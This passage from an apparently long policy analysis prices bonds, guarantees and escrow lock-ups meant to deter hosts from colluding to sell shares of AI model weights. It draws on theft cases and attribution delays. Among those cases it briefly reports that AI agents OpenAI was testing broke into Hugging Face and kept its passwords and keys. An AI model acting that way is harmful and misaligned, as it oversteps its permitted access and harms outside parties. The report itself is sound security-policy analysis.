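A developer can't make up for a host's limited capital by lending it the money for the bond. Suppose it lends a $50 million company $2 billion, which goes into escrow as the bond. If the host colludes in a theft and forfeits the bond, the developer gets its money back and the host owes $2 billion that it can't repay. The host's owners have lost only the $50 million company, just as they would have without the loan.

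Holding back part of the host's fees works better, because that money belongs to the host. Construction customers commonly withhold 5% to 10% of each payment until the work is finished. If Anthropic paid SpaceX the full $15 billion a year and put 10% of it in escrow, a $2 billion bond would build up in 16 months. But the bond would start at zero, and the host could sell its share on the first day. A host with heavy debt payments might also be unable to do without a tenth of its revenue.

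### Surety bonds

In a surety bond, an insurer guarantees that a company will meet an obligation. If the company doesn't, the insurer (the surety) pays the customer and then recovers the money from the company. The host would therefore not have to lock up cash upfront, but would still lose the full amount if someone proved it had colluded.

The threat of having to repay the surety would deter Amazon as well as a cash bond would, because Amazon could certainly repay it. The threat would deter a small host much less. The surety would compensate the developer, but the host could lose no more than it owns, which is the limit that Shavell identified for lawsuits.

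Sureties protect themselves by asking for collateral. In 2024 Donald Trump's lawyers told a New York court that about 30 surety companies had refused to accept real estate as security for a $464 million appeal bond. The lawyers said a surety would probably want cash or similar assets worth 120% of the bond, or about $557 million. The court reduced the bond to $175 million. If a surety asked a small host for 120% collateral in cash or similar assets, the host would find it harder to get the bond than to post the cash itself.

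Sureties also have limits. The US Treasury publishes a list of companies whose bonds the federal government accepts. None may write a single federal bond for more than 10% of its capital and surplus (roughly, its assets minus its liabilities) unless other insurers take on the excess. A private developer could ignore this rule, but it is a reasonable guide to what a careful surety would accept. Banks face a similar rule, described below. The table shows how much capital a guarantor would need to back one bond alone.

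| Bond | Surety, 10% limit | US national bank, 15% limit |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 billion | $6.7 billion |
| $2 billion | $20 billion | $13 billion |
| $10 billion | $100 billion | $67 billion |
| $50 billion | $500 billion | $333 billion |

Few insurers have $20 billion of capital, and only a handful have $100 billion. Several sureties can share a bond, so ten companies with $2 billion of capital each could back one host's $2 billion bond. But all the colluding hosts forfeit at the same time. If the same group of sureties backed all three hosts, one theft would cost it $4 billion, or about 40% of the roughly $10 billion that American sureties collect in premiums each year for all their bonds. Sureties also have no record of past cases from which to estimate how often hosts collude, and they would probably charge for that uncertainty.

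### Letters of credit

A standby letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay when someone presents certain documents. The bank checks only whether the documents match the terms, not whether the accusation in them is true, and it can't refuse to pay because the host disputes the accusation. Of the existing guarantees, this is the closest to a bond that a blockchain contract can slash.

How quickly a letter of credit pays out depends on the document required to trigger payment. A host would insist on an arbitrator's ruling that it had colluded, not just the developer's word, so the letter would not pay out until the arbitrator had ruled.

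A bank that pays out on a guarantee claims the money back from the host, so a small host would again have to provide collateral. A US national bank generally may not commit more than 15% of its capital and surplus to one borrower, although it can add another 10% if the borrower provides securities that are easy to sell. Loans and standby letters of credit count toward the same limit. Each of the four largest American banks could probably guarantee $10 billion for a host to which it had lent nothing else. Several banks would have to share a $50 billion guarantee.

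Letters of credit usually run for a year and renew automatically unless the bank gives notice. A bank is most likely to withdraw when the host's finances are getting worse, which is also when the developer most needs the guarantee. Contracts usually let the customer collect the full amount if the bank declines to renew and the company that bought the letter can't find another bank. For weight shares, that money would go into escrow as a cash bond, and the host would owe its bank $2 billion just as its finances were getting worse.

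### Texaco's $13 billion appeal bond

Texaco, then one of the largest American oil companies, once couldn't post a bond smaller than its net worth. In 1984 it bought Getty Oil, which had already agreed to a deal with a smaller company, Pennzoil. Pennzoil sued, and in November 1985 a Houston jury awarded it $10.5 billion.

Under Texas law, Texaco could stop Pennzoil from seizing its property during its appeal only by posting a bond for the whole judgment plus interest and costs. That came to more than $13 billion, over half of Texaco's net worth of roughly $23 billion. Most of that value was in oil fields, refineries and other assets that Texaco needed to operate, and no group of banks or sureties would guarantee a bond that large.

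A federal court in New York let Texaco post $1 billion instead of the full appeal bond. In April 1987 the US Supreme Court ruled that the federal court should not have interfered. Texaco filed for bankruptcy six days later, by which time some suppliers were demanding cash in advance or refusing to sell to it. Texaco and Pennzoil settled in December for $3 billion, less than a quarter of the full bond. Texas later capped appeal bonds at $25 million or half of the loser's net worth, whichever is smaller.

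The largest companies in the table are far from Texaco's position. A bond as large relative to equity as Texaco's would be about $250 billion for Amazon. For CoreWeave, it would have been slightly over $2 billion in September 2025, about the size the worked case requires.

Unlike Texaco, which had no choice about its bond, a host can turn down a contract it can't afford, but the bond it accepts may have to rise with the model's value. At the central commercial theft prices, each host's bond would have risen from $320 million in the first quarter of 2026 to nearly $1.2 billion in the third. A small host that had comfortably posted the original bond might be unable to post the larger one. A contract could let such a host return its share and leave, but it might have kept a copy, and the original bond would then have to deter it from selling that copy at the new price.

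### A nuclear-style pool that pays after the event

Hosts could also avoid locking up money by promising to pay only if a theft happens. American nuclear power companies do this under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each site carries $500 million of ordinary insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, paid at no more than about $25 million a year. With around 95 reactors, this makes roughly $16 billion available, almost none of it set aside in advance. Claims after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 came to about $71 million, so the ordinary insurance covered them.

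A similar pool of hosts could compensate a developer but would do little to deter theft. Suppose 20 hosts each promise $200 million, or $4 billion in total. If two collude in a theft, they pay $400 million and the other 18 pay $3.6 billion. With a one-in-four chance of having to pay, the colluders expect to lose $100 million and gain $1 billion. To deter them, each host would have to promise $2 billion, and the pool's members would have to be sure that the colluders could still pay when the money was due.

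Nuclear operators need little deterrence because an accident ruins their own plant, but a host that sells its share profits from the event the pool insures.

The pool gives its members a reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspection teams include staff from other companies' plants. Hosts could inspect one another too, but regular contact between the people who guard the shares might help them collude, so outside inspectors would be safer. After a theft, however, the pool works against the developer. Every member has to pay if someone proves the theft, so even innocent hosts would prefer that nobody did.

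### Clearing houses hold large sums for a few days

Clearing houses show that an industry can lock up very large sums against the misconduct or failure of its members. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade in financial contracts and protects each side if the other can't pay. In return, it collects a deposit, called margin, from each side. Clearing houses around the world hold hundreds of billions of dollars of margin at any time, mostly in cash and government bonds.

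If a member defaults, the clearing house first uses that member's margin and contribution to a shared default fund, then some of its own money, and then the other members' contributions. In September 2018 a Norwegian power trader, Einar Aas, defaulted at Nasdaq's clearing house in Stockholm. His deposits fell short by €114 million. The other members' contributions covered €107 million of that, and the members had to refill the fund within days.

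This order of payment suits weight shares better than the nuclear pool does, because the party at fault pays first. Each host could post its own bond as the deterrent and contribute to a shared fund that compensates the developer if the colluders' bonds aren't enough.

Margin can be small compared with the trades it protects, because the clearing house revalues every contract at least once a day and can close out a defaulting member's trades within days. For many swaps, American rules require enough margin to cover losses over five days in at least 99% of cases. Once the trades are closed out, the clearing house no longer needs the money and can return it.

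In the worked case, a developer that held bonds for only five days after the covered period would need a coalition bond of more than $200 billion to deter a $1 billion theft. With a median attribution delay of a year, the bond formula implies that only about 1% of provable thefts would come to light within five days, and the colluders' chance of forfeiting their bonds would be less than one in 200.

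## Attribution delays and how long a bond must stay locked

A clearing house can return a member's margin within days because a missed payment shows up at once. When two hosts exchange a file, nobody else sees it, so the developer has to guess how long proof of a theft would take and keep the bonds locked at least that long. In the bond formula, this guess is m, the median attribution delay. The worked cases assume that the tail lock-up equals m but don't specify m in months.

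A host forfeits its bond only after someone discovers the theft, identifies the culprit, and proves it to a judge. In recent thefts of secrets, discovery often took a year or more, and naming a culprit took weeks or months. Proof that a court would accept was rare.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Security firms use "dwell time" to mean the number of days between an intruder's entry and when the victim learns of it. The best regular figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that publishes an annual summary of the break-ins it investigates. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for 2025 cases, up from 11 the year before.

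That median is a poor guide to how long spies go undetected, because it also covers criminals who want the victim to know. In ransomware cases, where intruders typically lock a victim's files and demand payment, the attackers revealed the break-in 44% of the time. Of the groups Mandiant observed, 41% were financially motivated and only 16% were espionage groups. For espionage alone the median was 122 days, almost nine times the overall figure. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes the two kinds of intruder as moving further apart, with criminals seeking immediate impact and spies trying to stay hidden.

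The median was also 122 days for North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. They resemble a dishonest host more than hackers do, because their employers give them access.

The overall median happens to equal EigenLayer's 14-day withdrawal delay. If m is 14 days, a bond in that pool stays locked long enough to cover half the thefts that anyone ever attributes. With the espionage median instead, it covers about 8%.

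Even a 122-day lock is probably too short if hosts collude. Victims found 52% of the 2025 intrusions themselves, and outsiders alerted them to another 34%. If hosts pool their shares, the thieves are the people best placed to notice the theft, and the developer can't search their machines unless the contract allows it.

### Five dated cases

| Case | Theft | Discovery | Culprit named | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
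| BRICKSTORM intrusions | Various dates | 393 days after entry, on average | September 2025, as suspected China-linked groups | None public |
| Microsoft signing key (Storm-0558) | Perhaps April to August 2021 | June 2023 | July 2023 | None public |
| Salt Typhoon | From 2021 at the latest | Public from autumn 2024 | January 2025 | Sanctions, but no trial |
| Linwei Ding, Google | May 2022 to May 2023 | December 2023 | March 2024 | Jury verdict in January 2026, partly overturned in August |
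| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | By 16 July | 20 July | OpenAI's own admission, 21 July |

BRICKSTORM is a hidden program that gives intruders remote access to a network. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025), in *Another BRICKSTORM*, report that intruders using it went unnoticed in American law firms, software companies and other businesses for an average of 393 days, and in several cases downloaded the victim's source code. If intrusions come to light at a constant rate, as the bond formula assumes, the median is about 270 days, because a few very long intrusions pull the average up.

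The theft of the Microsoft key most closely resembles the pooling of shares, because the thieves copied a small secret and left no trace. The key signs the tokens that prove a user has logged in. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Chinese-linked group Storm-0558 used it to read the email of senior American officials from May 2023. The State Department noticed about a month later, because it had paid for extra logging and written its own alert. Microsoft believes, without specific evidence, that the theft was connected to the group's break-in to its corporate network between April and August 2021. If so, discovery took 22 to 26 months, and it happened only because the thieves used the key against an organization that was monitoring its systems. If a state ran stolen weights on its own isolated computers,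 nobody else would be able to detect the theft that way.

Salt Typhoon, another Chinese-linked group, broke into telephone and internet companies. It has operated since at least 2021, according to Decipher's *US Gov Links Private Chinese Firms to Salt Typhoon Hacks* (2025), or since at least 2019, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). It was therefore active for three to five years before the press reported the breaches at American carriers. That is an upper limit on the delay for any single victim, since the group may have breached some of them later.

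Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centers to his personal Google Cloud account. He did this from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* While he was in China pitching his own company to investors, an intern used his badge to make him appear to be at the office. Google caught him making another upload in December 2023, 19 months after the first.

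### Naming a culprit

After victims discovered a theft or breach, they or their governments usually identified a suspect within months. Microsoft publicly blamed Storm-0558 26 days after the State Department's first alert. The US Treasury sanctioned a company in Sichuan over Salt Typhoon in January 2025, a few months after the breaches became public. In August 2025, NSA (2025) linked the activity to at least two more Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The advisory drew on investigations up to July, according to CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency. Prosecutors charged Ding three months after Google caught him.

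The Hugging Face breach was attributed much faster. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company, which hosts models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by AI agents, but Hugging Face couldn't identify the model behind them. An internal alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its agents had saved, and Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

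The companies made this link in a day because both disclosed what they knew. A host that has sold its share holds similar records and has a strong incentive to destroy them. The bond terms could require hosts to send their access logs to an outside company as soon as the logs are created, but colluders could still copy a share on a machine that keeps no logs.

The outside company would have to keep the logs for as long as the bond stays locked, because a longer lock adds little once the evidence is gone. Companies commonly delete logs after 90 days, and Yoder and colleagues found that in many BRICKSTORM cases the evidence of how the intruders got in no longer existed when investigators looked for it. In several cases the intruders had also removed the BRICKSTORM malware, and investigators found it only in old backups.

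### Proof that would forfeit a bond

Governments and security firms can name a group based on intelligence, but a judge deciding whether to forfeit $2 billion needs evidence that a particular host passed on its share. In the BRICKSTORM, Storm-0558 and Salt Typhoon cases, nobody has publicly tested such evidence in court.

Even a well-resourced victim can be wrong about how a theft happened. Microsoft worked through 46 hypotheses about how Storm-0558 got the key, including theft by an insider. In September 2023 it announced that the thieves had most probably found the key in a file saved when a system crashed. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November that this was inaccurate, but didn't correct the announcement until March 2024. At that point it still didn't know how or when the key had been stolen. If a similar mistake blamed an innocent host, EigenLayer's seven-day delay before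 forfeited money moves would be far too short to correct it.

Of the five cases, only Ding's went to trial. A jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The verdict came 22 months after the indictment and 44 months after the first upload. In August 2026 the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret counts stood, and Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

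A bond that a host forfeits only for selling to a foreign government could fail for the same lack of evidence. The terms should require proof only that the host let its share go, not who received it or why.

Ding's sentence also weakens the case for relying on prison to deter employees who have no bond to lose. Each trade-secret count carries up to ten years. He received a year less a day and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

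### Estimating the median delay

The time a neutral arbitrator takes to decide a case doesn't have to count toward m. The terms could freeze a bond as soon as the developer names a host and gives the arbitrator enough evidence to justify a hearing. The lock then has to cover only the time needed to discover the theft and name a host. But a developer could abuse this by accusing every departing host, so it should have to compensate the host if the accusation fails.

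The cases suggest several values for m:

| Basis | m |
|---|---|
| Espionage median of four months to discovery, plus one month to name a culprit, as with Storm-0558 | 5 months |
| Nine months to discovery, as estimated for BRICKSTORM, plus three months to name a culprit, as with Ding | 12 months |
| The Microsoft key, if the thieves took it in 2021 | About 24 months |
| Ding, from the first upload to the verdict, with no freeze | 44 months |

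Twelve months is a reasonable but rough central value. Adding two medians tends to understate the median of the total, because a long delay at either stage makes the whole case late.

### Thefts missing from the record

In the bond formula, undiscovered thefts reduce q, the chance that collusion is ever attributed, but don't affect m, because nobody can date them. The five cases can't help estimate q, since each is on the list only because someone discovered it.

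Slow discoveries distort m because the slowest haven't happened yet. Suppose thefts occur at a steady rate, all of them eventually come to light, and the true median delay is three years. An investigator who collects every known theft from the past three years will find only 28% of the thefts that took place in that period. Among those, the median delay will be about nine months, a quarter of the true figure.

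The average length of BRICKSTORM intrusions is probably an underestimate. Google expects companies to keep finding traces of the malware for at least two years, according to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*. Many of those intrusions will have lasted longer than the ones already counted.

Prosecutors prefer cases they can win, so prosecuted cases also overrepresent thieves who left good evidence. In the other direction, firms publicise long campaigns because they are remarkable, so the ordinary spy may be easier to catch than BRICKSTORM's operators. That might justify an m of less than 12 months for break-ins. For collusion, where there is no intruder to notice, the true figure is more likely to be longer.

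### What a lock of days or years covers

The table gives the share of eventually attributed thefts that are attributed before the bond is released, assuming the hosts sell on the last day of the covered period. The last column gives the coalition bond needed to deter a $1 billion theft if half of all thefts are eventually attributed and m is 12 months.

| Tail lock-up | m = 5 months | m = 12 months | m = 24 months | m = 44 months | Coalition bond (m = 12 months) |
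|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.1% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% | $151 billion |
| 14 days | 6.2% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 0.7% | $76 billion |
| 1 year | 81% | 50% | 29% | 17% | $4 billion |
| 3 years | 99% | 87.5% | 65% | 43% | $2.3 billion |

The short locks fail at every value of m, so the uncertainty about m hardly matters for them. It matters more for a three-year lock, where the coalition bond rises from $2.3 billion to $3.1 billion if m is 24 months, and to $4.6 billion if m is 44 months.

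The earlier estimate that EigenCloud's whole pool could deter a theft worth about $700 million assumed a lock as long as the median delay. With a median delay of 12 months and a 14-day lock, the same pool could deter a theft worth only about $37 million, well below even the lowest estimate of the theft price.

A Symbiotic vault with a three-year epoch could guarantee a three-year lock, but someone who asked to withdraw at the start of an epoch would have to wait six years, until the end of the next one. Few cryptocurrency holders are likely to accept that, so the hosts would probably have to lock up their own money under a separate contract.

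### Shares that a host keeps

Another reason for a long lock, besides slow attribution, is that a host can secretly keep its share when its contract ends, wait to get its bond back, and then sell the share. The host can show the developer an empty disk, but no inspection can prove that it has no other copy. If the developer split only the key to an encrypted model, the host's share might fit on a slip of paper.

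A signed statement that company files have been deleted also provides little assurance. According to his indictment, Ding signed one in December 2023 covering all the Google information in his possession, without mentioning his earlier uploads. The US Department of Justice says he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer the same month.

Replacing the shares from time to time reduces the problem. In the earlier example, the weight was 42 and three hosts held 12, 83 and 53. Suppose the developer has them add 20, 40 and 60, wrapping around at 101. Their new shares are 32, 22 and 12, which still encode 42. If host 1 has left with its old share of 12 and combines it with host 2's new share of 22, it gets 2 × 12 − 22 = 2 instead of 42.

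An old share works only with another old share from the same period. A host that joins after the shares are replaced never holds one, so it can't help host 1 recover the weight. But if host 2 kept its old share, 83, the two can still recover it. Replacing the shares makes it harder for a departed host to find a partner, but the developer can't know whether the other hosts deleted their old shares.

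### How long the weights stay worth stealing

The bond has to stay locked until the weights are no longer worth much, which should be fairly soon for ordinary uses. Free models are only six or seven months behind the frontier, so a buyer who waits that long can probably download something comparable. The cost of training an equivalent model also halves about every six months at recent rates of improvement.

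If the covered period runs for a year after hosting ends and a three-year tail follows it, a host waits four years to get its bond back. That is too cautious if the price of the weights falls in the meantime. The next table starts from weights worth $1 billion when hosting ends.

| Time since hosting ended | Value halves every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $250 million | $500 million | $710 million |
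| 2 years | $63 million | $250 million | $500 million |
| 3 years | $16 million | $125 million | $350 million |
| 5 years | $1 million | $31 million | $180 million |

Suppose the coalition bond is $2.3 billion and stays locked for three years after hosting ends. If the weights' value halves every six months, a sale is profitable only from about the last week of the lock onward, when the weights fetch at most $16 million. If their value halves every two years, a sale is profitable throughout the last nine months of the lock, at prices of around $350 million to $460 million.

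Releasing most of the bond early doesn't work well even when the weights lose value quickly. If the developer kept only about $670 million one year after hosting ended, that would be enough to deter a coalition of hosts from selling the weights at that point, but not from selling them for $1 billion on the last day of hosting. Hosts that sold on the last day would get most of their bond back before half of the attributable thefts had come to light, so their expected loss would be only about $700 million.

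Some capabilities may stay valuable for much longer than free models take to catch up. One argument for this is that free models and distillers catch up fastest with what developers sell, and developers withhold their most dangerous abilities. For hacking, the six- to seven-month gap on cyber tests is evidence against this. An old model also becomes less useful for hacking as defenders use newer ones to find and fix flaws.

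The argument is stronger for biological weapons, because human bodies can't be patched like software. A model that can guide someone through making a pathogen will still be able to do so in ten years. Secrets can also outlive their expected use. Microsoft meant to retire its 2016 key in March 2021, but the key still opened mailboxes in 2023.

However, an ability that stays dangerous keeps its price only if other developers keep it out of the models they publish. Good safeguards at other developers would therefore give hosts something to sell for longer.

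The buyers most interested in old but dangerous weights may have little money. Suppose a terrorist group could pay $5 million for them. With one year left on the lock and m at 12 months, a coalition bond of $20 million, made up of $10 million from each of two hosts, would deter the sale. A developer could return the large bonds after three years and keep $10 million from each host for another ten years. This would leave the weights exposed to a government that still valued them at hundreds of millions of dollars. Deterring that buyer would require keeping the bond in the billions for as long as the weights held that value.

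## What it costs to keep the bond locked: a worked estimate

An honest host gets its bond back, but it has billions of dollars tied up for years and will charge the developer for that. If a state would pay $1 billion for the weights, keeping the bonds locked costs roughly $580 million per model.

### The price of locked money

The net capital cost, s, is the yearly return that investors require on the locked money minus what the money earns while locked. Suppose a host borrows $100 at 8%, and the escrow holder puts it into US Treasury securities that pay 5%. The host pays $8 a year and receives $5, so s is 3%.

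Two-year Treasuries paid 4.85% on 3 December 2026, according to *US Treasury yields fall as 10-year stays above 5%* (More, 2026). The Federal Reserve is still raising interest rates, but this affects the net cost, s, less than one might expect, because a host's borrowing costs and interest income tend to move together. If the escrow account paid no interest, a net cost of 5% would rise to nearly 10%.

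What a host pays above the Treasury yield depends mostly on how likely lenders think it is to go bankrupt.

| Company | Yield on its bonds, 1 December 2026 | Premium over Treasuries | Yearly price of insuring its debt, late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5.47% | 0.6% | – |
| Alphabet | – | – | 0.94% |
| Oracle | 8.67% | 3.65% | 3.56% |
| CoreWeave | 16.17% | 11.3% | 13.14% |

The bond yields come from *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*, a German market report that took them from a single data provider without checking them independently. The insurance prices in *KI-Schulden* (2026) come from other providers, whose figures for Oracle agree closely.

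Hosts can also sell stock. A common rule of thumb adds four or five percentage points to the Treasury yield to get the return shareholders expect from a company of average risk. That return is about 10%, so s is about 5%. This is probably too high for a large host, since shareholders who want 10% from data centers should accept less on money held in Treasuries. The estimates below use 5%, which is also close to the average of the three premiums in the table.

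An honest host might also lose its bond by mistake. If the chance of that is 1% a year, it adds one percentage point to s, which for Amazon is more than the cost of borrowing the money.

The premium can change quickly during a lock-up of several years. CoreWeave sold bonds at yields below 10% in April and June 2026, and by 13 October they yielded 15% (Protos, *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early*, 2026). Borrowing costs had been falling in June, when Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion at 7% for a CoreWeave data center, compared with 10% the previous November (Stan, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*, 2026). A host can avoid this risk by borrowing at a fixed rate for the whole lock-up, unless the developer later asks it to add to the bond.

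### Financing that only looks cheap

In September CoreWeave (2026) sold $3.7 billion of notes that pay 2.875% a year, less than Treasuries pay. That rate understates the cost of the money, so a host that put it into a collateral bond would only appear to make a profit. Lenders accept the low rate because they can exchange the notes for stock at about $97.85 a share, 22.5% above the price at the time. Shareholders bear the rest of the cost by giving up part of any rise in the stock.

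Loans secured on good assets are cheaper too. In December a separate company that CoreWeave had set up borrowed $4.35 billion at three percentage points above the benchmark rate, secured on chips that serve a contract with Meta, according to udn's *需求強！CoreWeave籌43.5億美元、認購金額破百億 成功壓低借款成本*. A lender might offer a similar rate for a loan secured on the returned bond. But if the lender can claim only the bond, the host loses nothing when it forfeits, and the bond no longer deters the host. If the lender can also claim the host's other assets, the bond still deters the host, up to the value of those assets.

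A host that uses a guarantee instead of locking up cash pays a yearly fee. Sureties commonly charge 1% to 3% a year for construction bonds, and a bank's fee for a letter of credit is usually close to the margin it would charge on a loan. For a host like CoreWeave, a guarantor would probably want a much higher fee or cash collateral, and with cash collateral the host would again bear the cost of locking up money.

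Restaking appears to be the cheapest option, but its rate is not a realistic value of s for a bond meant to deter the host, because the money belongs to other people, who can withdraw it at two weeks' notice. EigenCloud's depositors earned about $17.1 million in the year to December, according to DefiLlama, on a pool that averaged about $7.5 billion, or roughly 0.2%.

### The cheapest lock-up

The carrying cost is what it costs to keep all the bonds for one model locked until the hosts get them back:

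carrying cost = s × (n/k) × (V/q) × (H + T) / (1 − 2^(−T/m))

The coalition bond is V/q divided by 1 − 2^(−T/m), as in the bond formula. Multiplying it by n/k gives the total for all the hosts, and the money stays locked for H + T years. The covered period, H, is set at one year here, which allows about four months while the model is the developer's newest and another eight for free models to catch up. The median attribution delay, m, is also one year.

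A longer tail allows a smaller bond but keeps it locked for longer. The table assumes a theft price of $1 billion, a 50% chance of attribution, a 2-of-3 scheme and an s of 5%.

| Tail lock-up (T) | Coalition bond | Total locked | Years locked | Carrying cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $12.6 billion | $18.9 billion | 1.25 | $1.18 billion |
| 6 months | $6.8 billion | $10.2 billion | 1.5 | $770 million |
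| 1 year | $4 billion | $6 billion | 2 | $600 million |
| 17 months | $3.2 billion | $4.8 billion | 2.4 | $580 million |
| 2 years | $2.7 billion | $4 billion | 3 | $600 million |
| 3 years | $2.3 billion | $3.4 billion | 4 | $690 million |
| 5 years | $2.1 billion | $3.1 billion | 6 | $930 million |

The tail is cheapest when extending it by a day would shrink the bond by the same percentage as it would lengthen the lock. This happens when 2^(T/m) = 1 + 0.693 × (H + T)/m. If H and m are both one year, T is about 1.4 years, or 17 months.

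The cost barely changes between a one-year and a two-year lock-up, so the developer can choose the length for other reasons. Hosts can raise only limited money, which is a good reason to go longer. A three-year tail costs about 18% more than the cheapest one, but hosts have to raise 28% less money.

### The cost at each theft price

With these assumptions, the carrying cost the developer pays is always 58% of the theft price. At a theft price of $10 billion, the coalition bond would be about $32 billion, the hosts would lock up $48 billion, and the carrying cost would be about $5.8 billion. The table uses the earlier commercial and state estimates. The last column compares the cost with four months of Anthropic's revenue, which is $22.6 billion based on the $16.96 billion it reported for the third quarter.

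| Theft price | Each host's bond | Total locked | Carrying cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $140 million (commercial, low) | $220 million | $670 million | $81 million | 0.4% |
| $300 million (state, low) | $480 million | $1.4 billion | $170 million | 0.8% |
| $590 million (commercial, central) | $940 million | $2.8 billion | $340 million | 1.5% |
| $1 billion (state, central) | $1.6 billion | $4.8 billion | $580 million | 2.6% |
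| $3.1 billion (commercial, high) | $5 billion | $15 billion | $1.8 billion | 8% |
| $8 billion (state, high) | $12.8 billion | $38 billion | $4.6 billion | 21% |

OpenAI earns less, with annualized revenue of $50 billion at the end of November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), so the central state estimate would take about 3.5% of its revenue over four months. The percentages would also be higher as a share of a single model's revenue, since Anthropic sells four tiers of Claude at once. If the newest model brought in half the revenue, the percentages would double.

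A frontier developer could pay the central estimates without much trouble. The high state estimate would take almost a third of the $15 billion that Anthropic earns from its models in four months, and a developer would be unlikely to pay that without public money.

### Whether hosts could absorb the cost

Anthropic's prospectus gives a rough idea of what its hosts earn. Tom's Hardware lists the size and length of each contract, which give the yearly payments below. The table assumes that each host posts the $1.6 billion bond from the central state case. It uses Amazon's borrowing premium for Microsoft, the price of insuring Alphabet's debt for Google, and CoreWeave's borrowing premium for Lambda, a smaller company that rents out AI chips.

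| Host | Yearly payment from Anthropic | Yearly cost of the bond | Share of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $11 billion | $10 million | 0.1% |
| Google | $15.6 billion | $15 million | 0.1% |
| Microsoft | $6.8 billion | $10 million | 0.1% |
| Lambda | $5 billion | $180 million | 3.6% |

The three giants could carry a bond for almost nothing, but they need one least. The cost is highest for the hosts with the weakest finances, though even they could afford it if they did enough business with the developer. Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave Lands Higher-Priced AI Compute Deals* reports that CoreWeave was signing short contracts at about $40 million a year per megawatt of computing. At that price, carrying the bond would take all the revenue from 4.5 megawatts, or 9% of the revenue from 50 megawatts.

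A host that only stores a share of the weights earns too little to cover the cost of the bond. Cloud companies charge roughly $25 a month to store a terabyte, while the bond costs at least $10 million a year, so the developer would have to pay nearly all of that as a separate fee. This matters because the cryptographic proofs of collusion suit stored weights better than running models.

The bond also stays locked after hosting ends. Either side can end Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice after March 2027. If hosting ended that summer, SpaceXAI would wait about two years for its bond, with no fees to cover the cost. A host would therefore insist that the developer keep paying until the escrow holder returns the money.

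### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the $580 million case and changes one input at a time, using the cheapest tail lock-up each time.

| Input | Range | Carrying cost |
|---|---|---|
| Theft price (V) | $140 million to $8 billion | $81 million to $4.6 billion |
| Net capital cost (s) | 0.6% to 11.3% | $70 million to $1.3 billion |
| Chance of attribution (q) | 0.9 to 0.1 | $320 million to $2.9 billion |
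| Median attribution delay (m) | 5 to 44 months | $370 million to $1.4 billion |
| Covered period (H) | 6 months to 2 years | $450 million to $800 million |
| Scheme | 3 of 3 to 5 of 9 | $390 million to $700 million |

The theft price affects the carrying cost most over these ranges, but q, the probability that investigators can prove a theft, has the least evidence behind it. If they could prove only one theft in a hundred, the carrying cost would be $29 billion, more than Anthropic's revenue over the four months.

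A wrong forecast of s only makes the bond cost more or less than expected, and the developer can look up a host's borrowing cost on any trading day. If the developer overestimates q or underestimates m, it pays the expected price for a bond that is too small. A bond sized to deter a $1 billion sale at an even chance of attribution would deter a sale worth only $200 million if the true chance were one in ten. If m were really 44 months, the same bond would deter a sale worth about $375 million.

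### A new model every few months

Each set of bonds stays locked for about 29 months, but developers release models far more often. With a release every six months, about five sets would be in force at once, and with one every three months, about ten. At a theft price of $1 billion per model, the hosts would have $23 billion to $46 billion locked up, at a cost of $1.2 billion to $2.3 billion a year. That cost is 1.7% to 3.4% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, but each of the three hosts would have to put up $7.7 billion to $15.5 billion.

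A single standing bond for all the models would be much cheaper, but the hosts can lose it only once. Suppose the developer releases a model every three months and keeps one coalition bond of $3.2 billion. Two hosts sell each new model to the same buyer for $1 billion. They have about a 63% chance of completing four sales before anyone proves the earlier ones. If they keep selling until someone catches them, they can expect to collect about $4.7 billion and then lose the $3.2 billion bond.

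So the standing bond has to be about $4.7 billion, compared with $31 billion for separate coalition bonds on the same models. It can be smaller because every sale gives investigators another chance to find proof, and the first proof ends the hosts' access to new models.

This saving depends on the thefts having independent chances of discovery, which they may not have. If half of all colluding groups have a method that leaves no trace, those groups can sell every release for as long as they host. Deterring ten sales in a row would then require a standing bond of about $13 billion, plus about $4 billion for each further year of hosting.

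The buyer may also not pay full price for every release. OpenAI's sales surged after it released GPT-6 in September, then stalled after GPT-6.2, and Hindustan Times attributes the stall largely to that model's lackluster debut. A buyer who already had the stolen GPT-6 weights would have little reason to pay $1 billion for GPT-6.2. The standing bond could be smaller if most releases were like GPT-6.2, but the developer sets the bond before it knows how customers will respond to the model.

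### Requiring more hosts to collude

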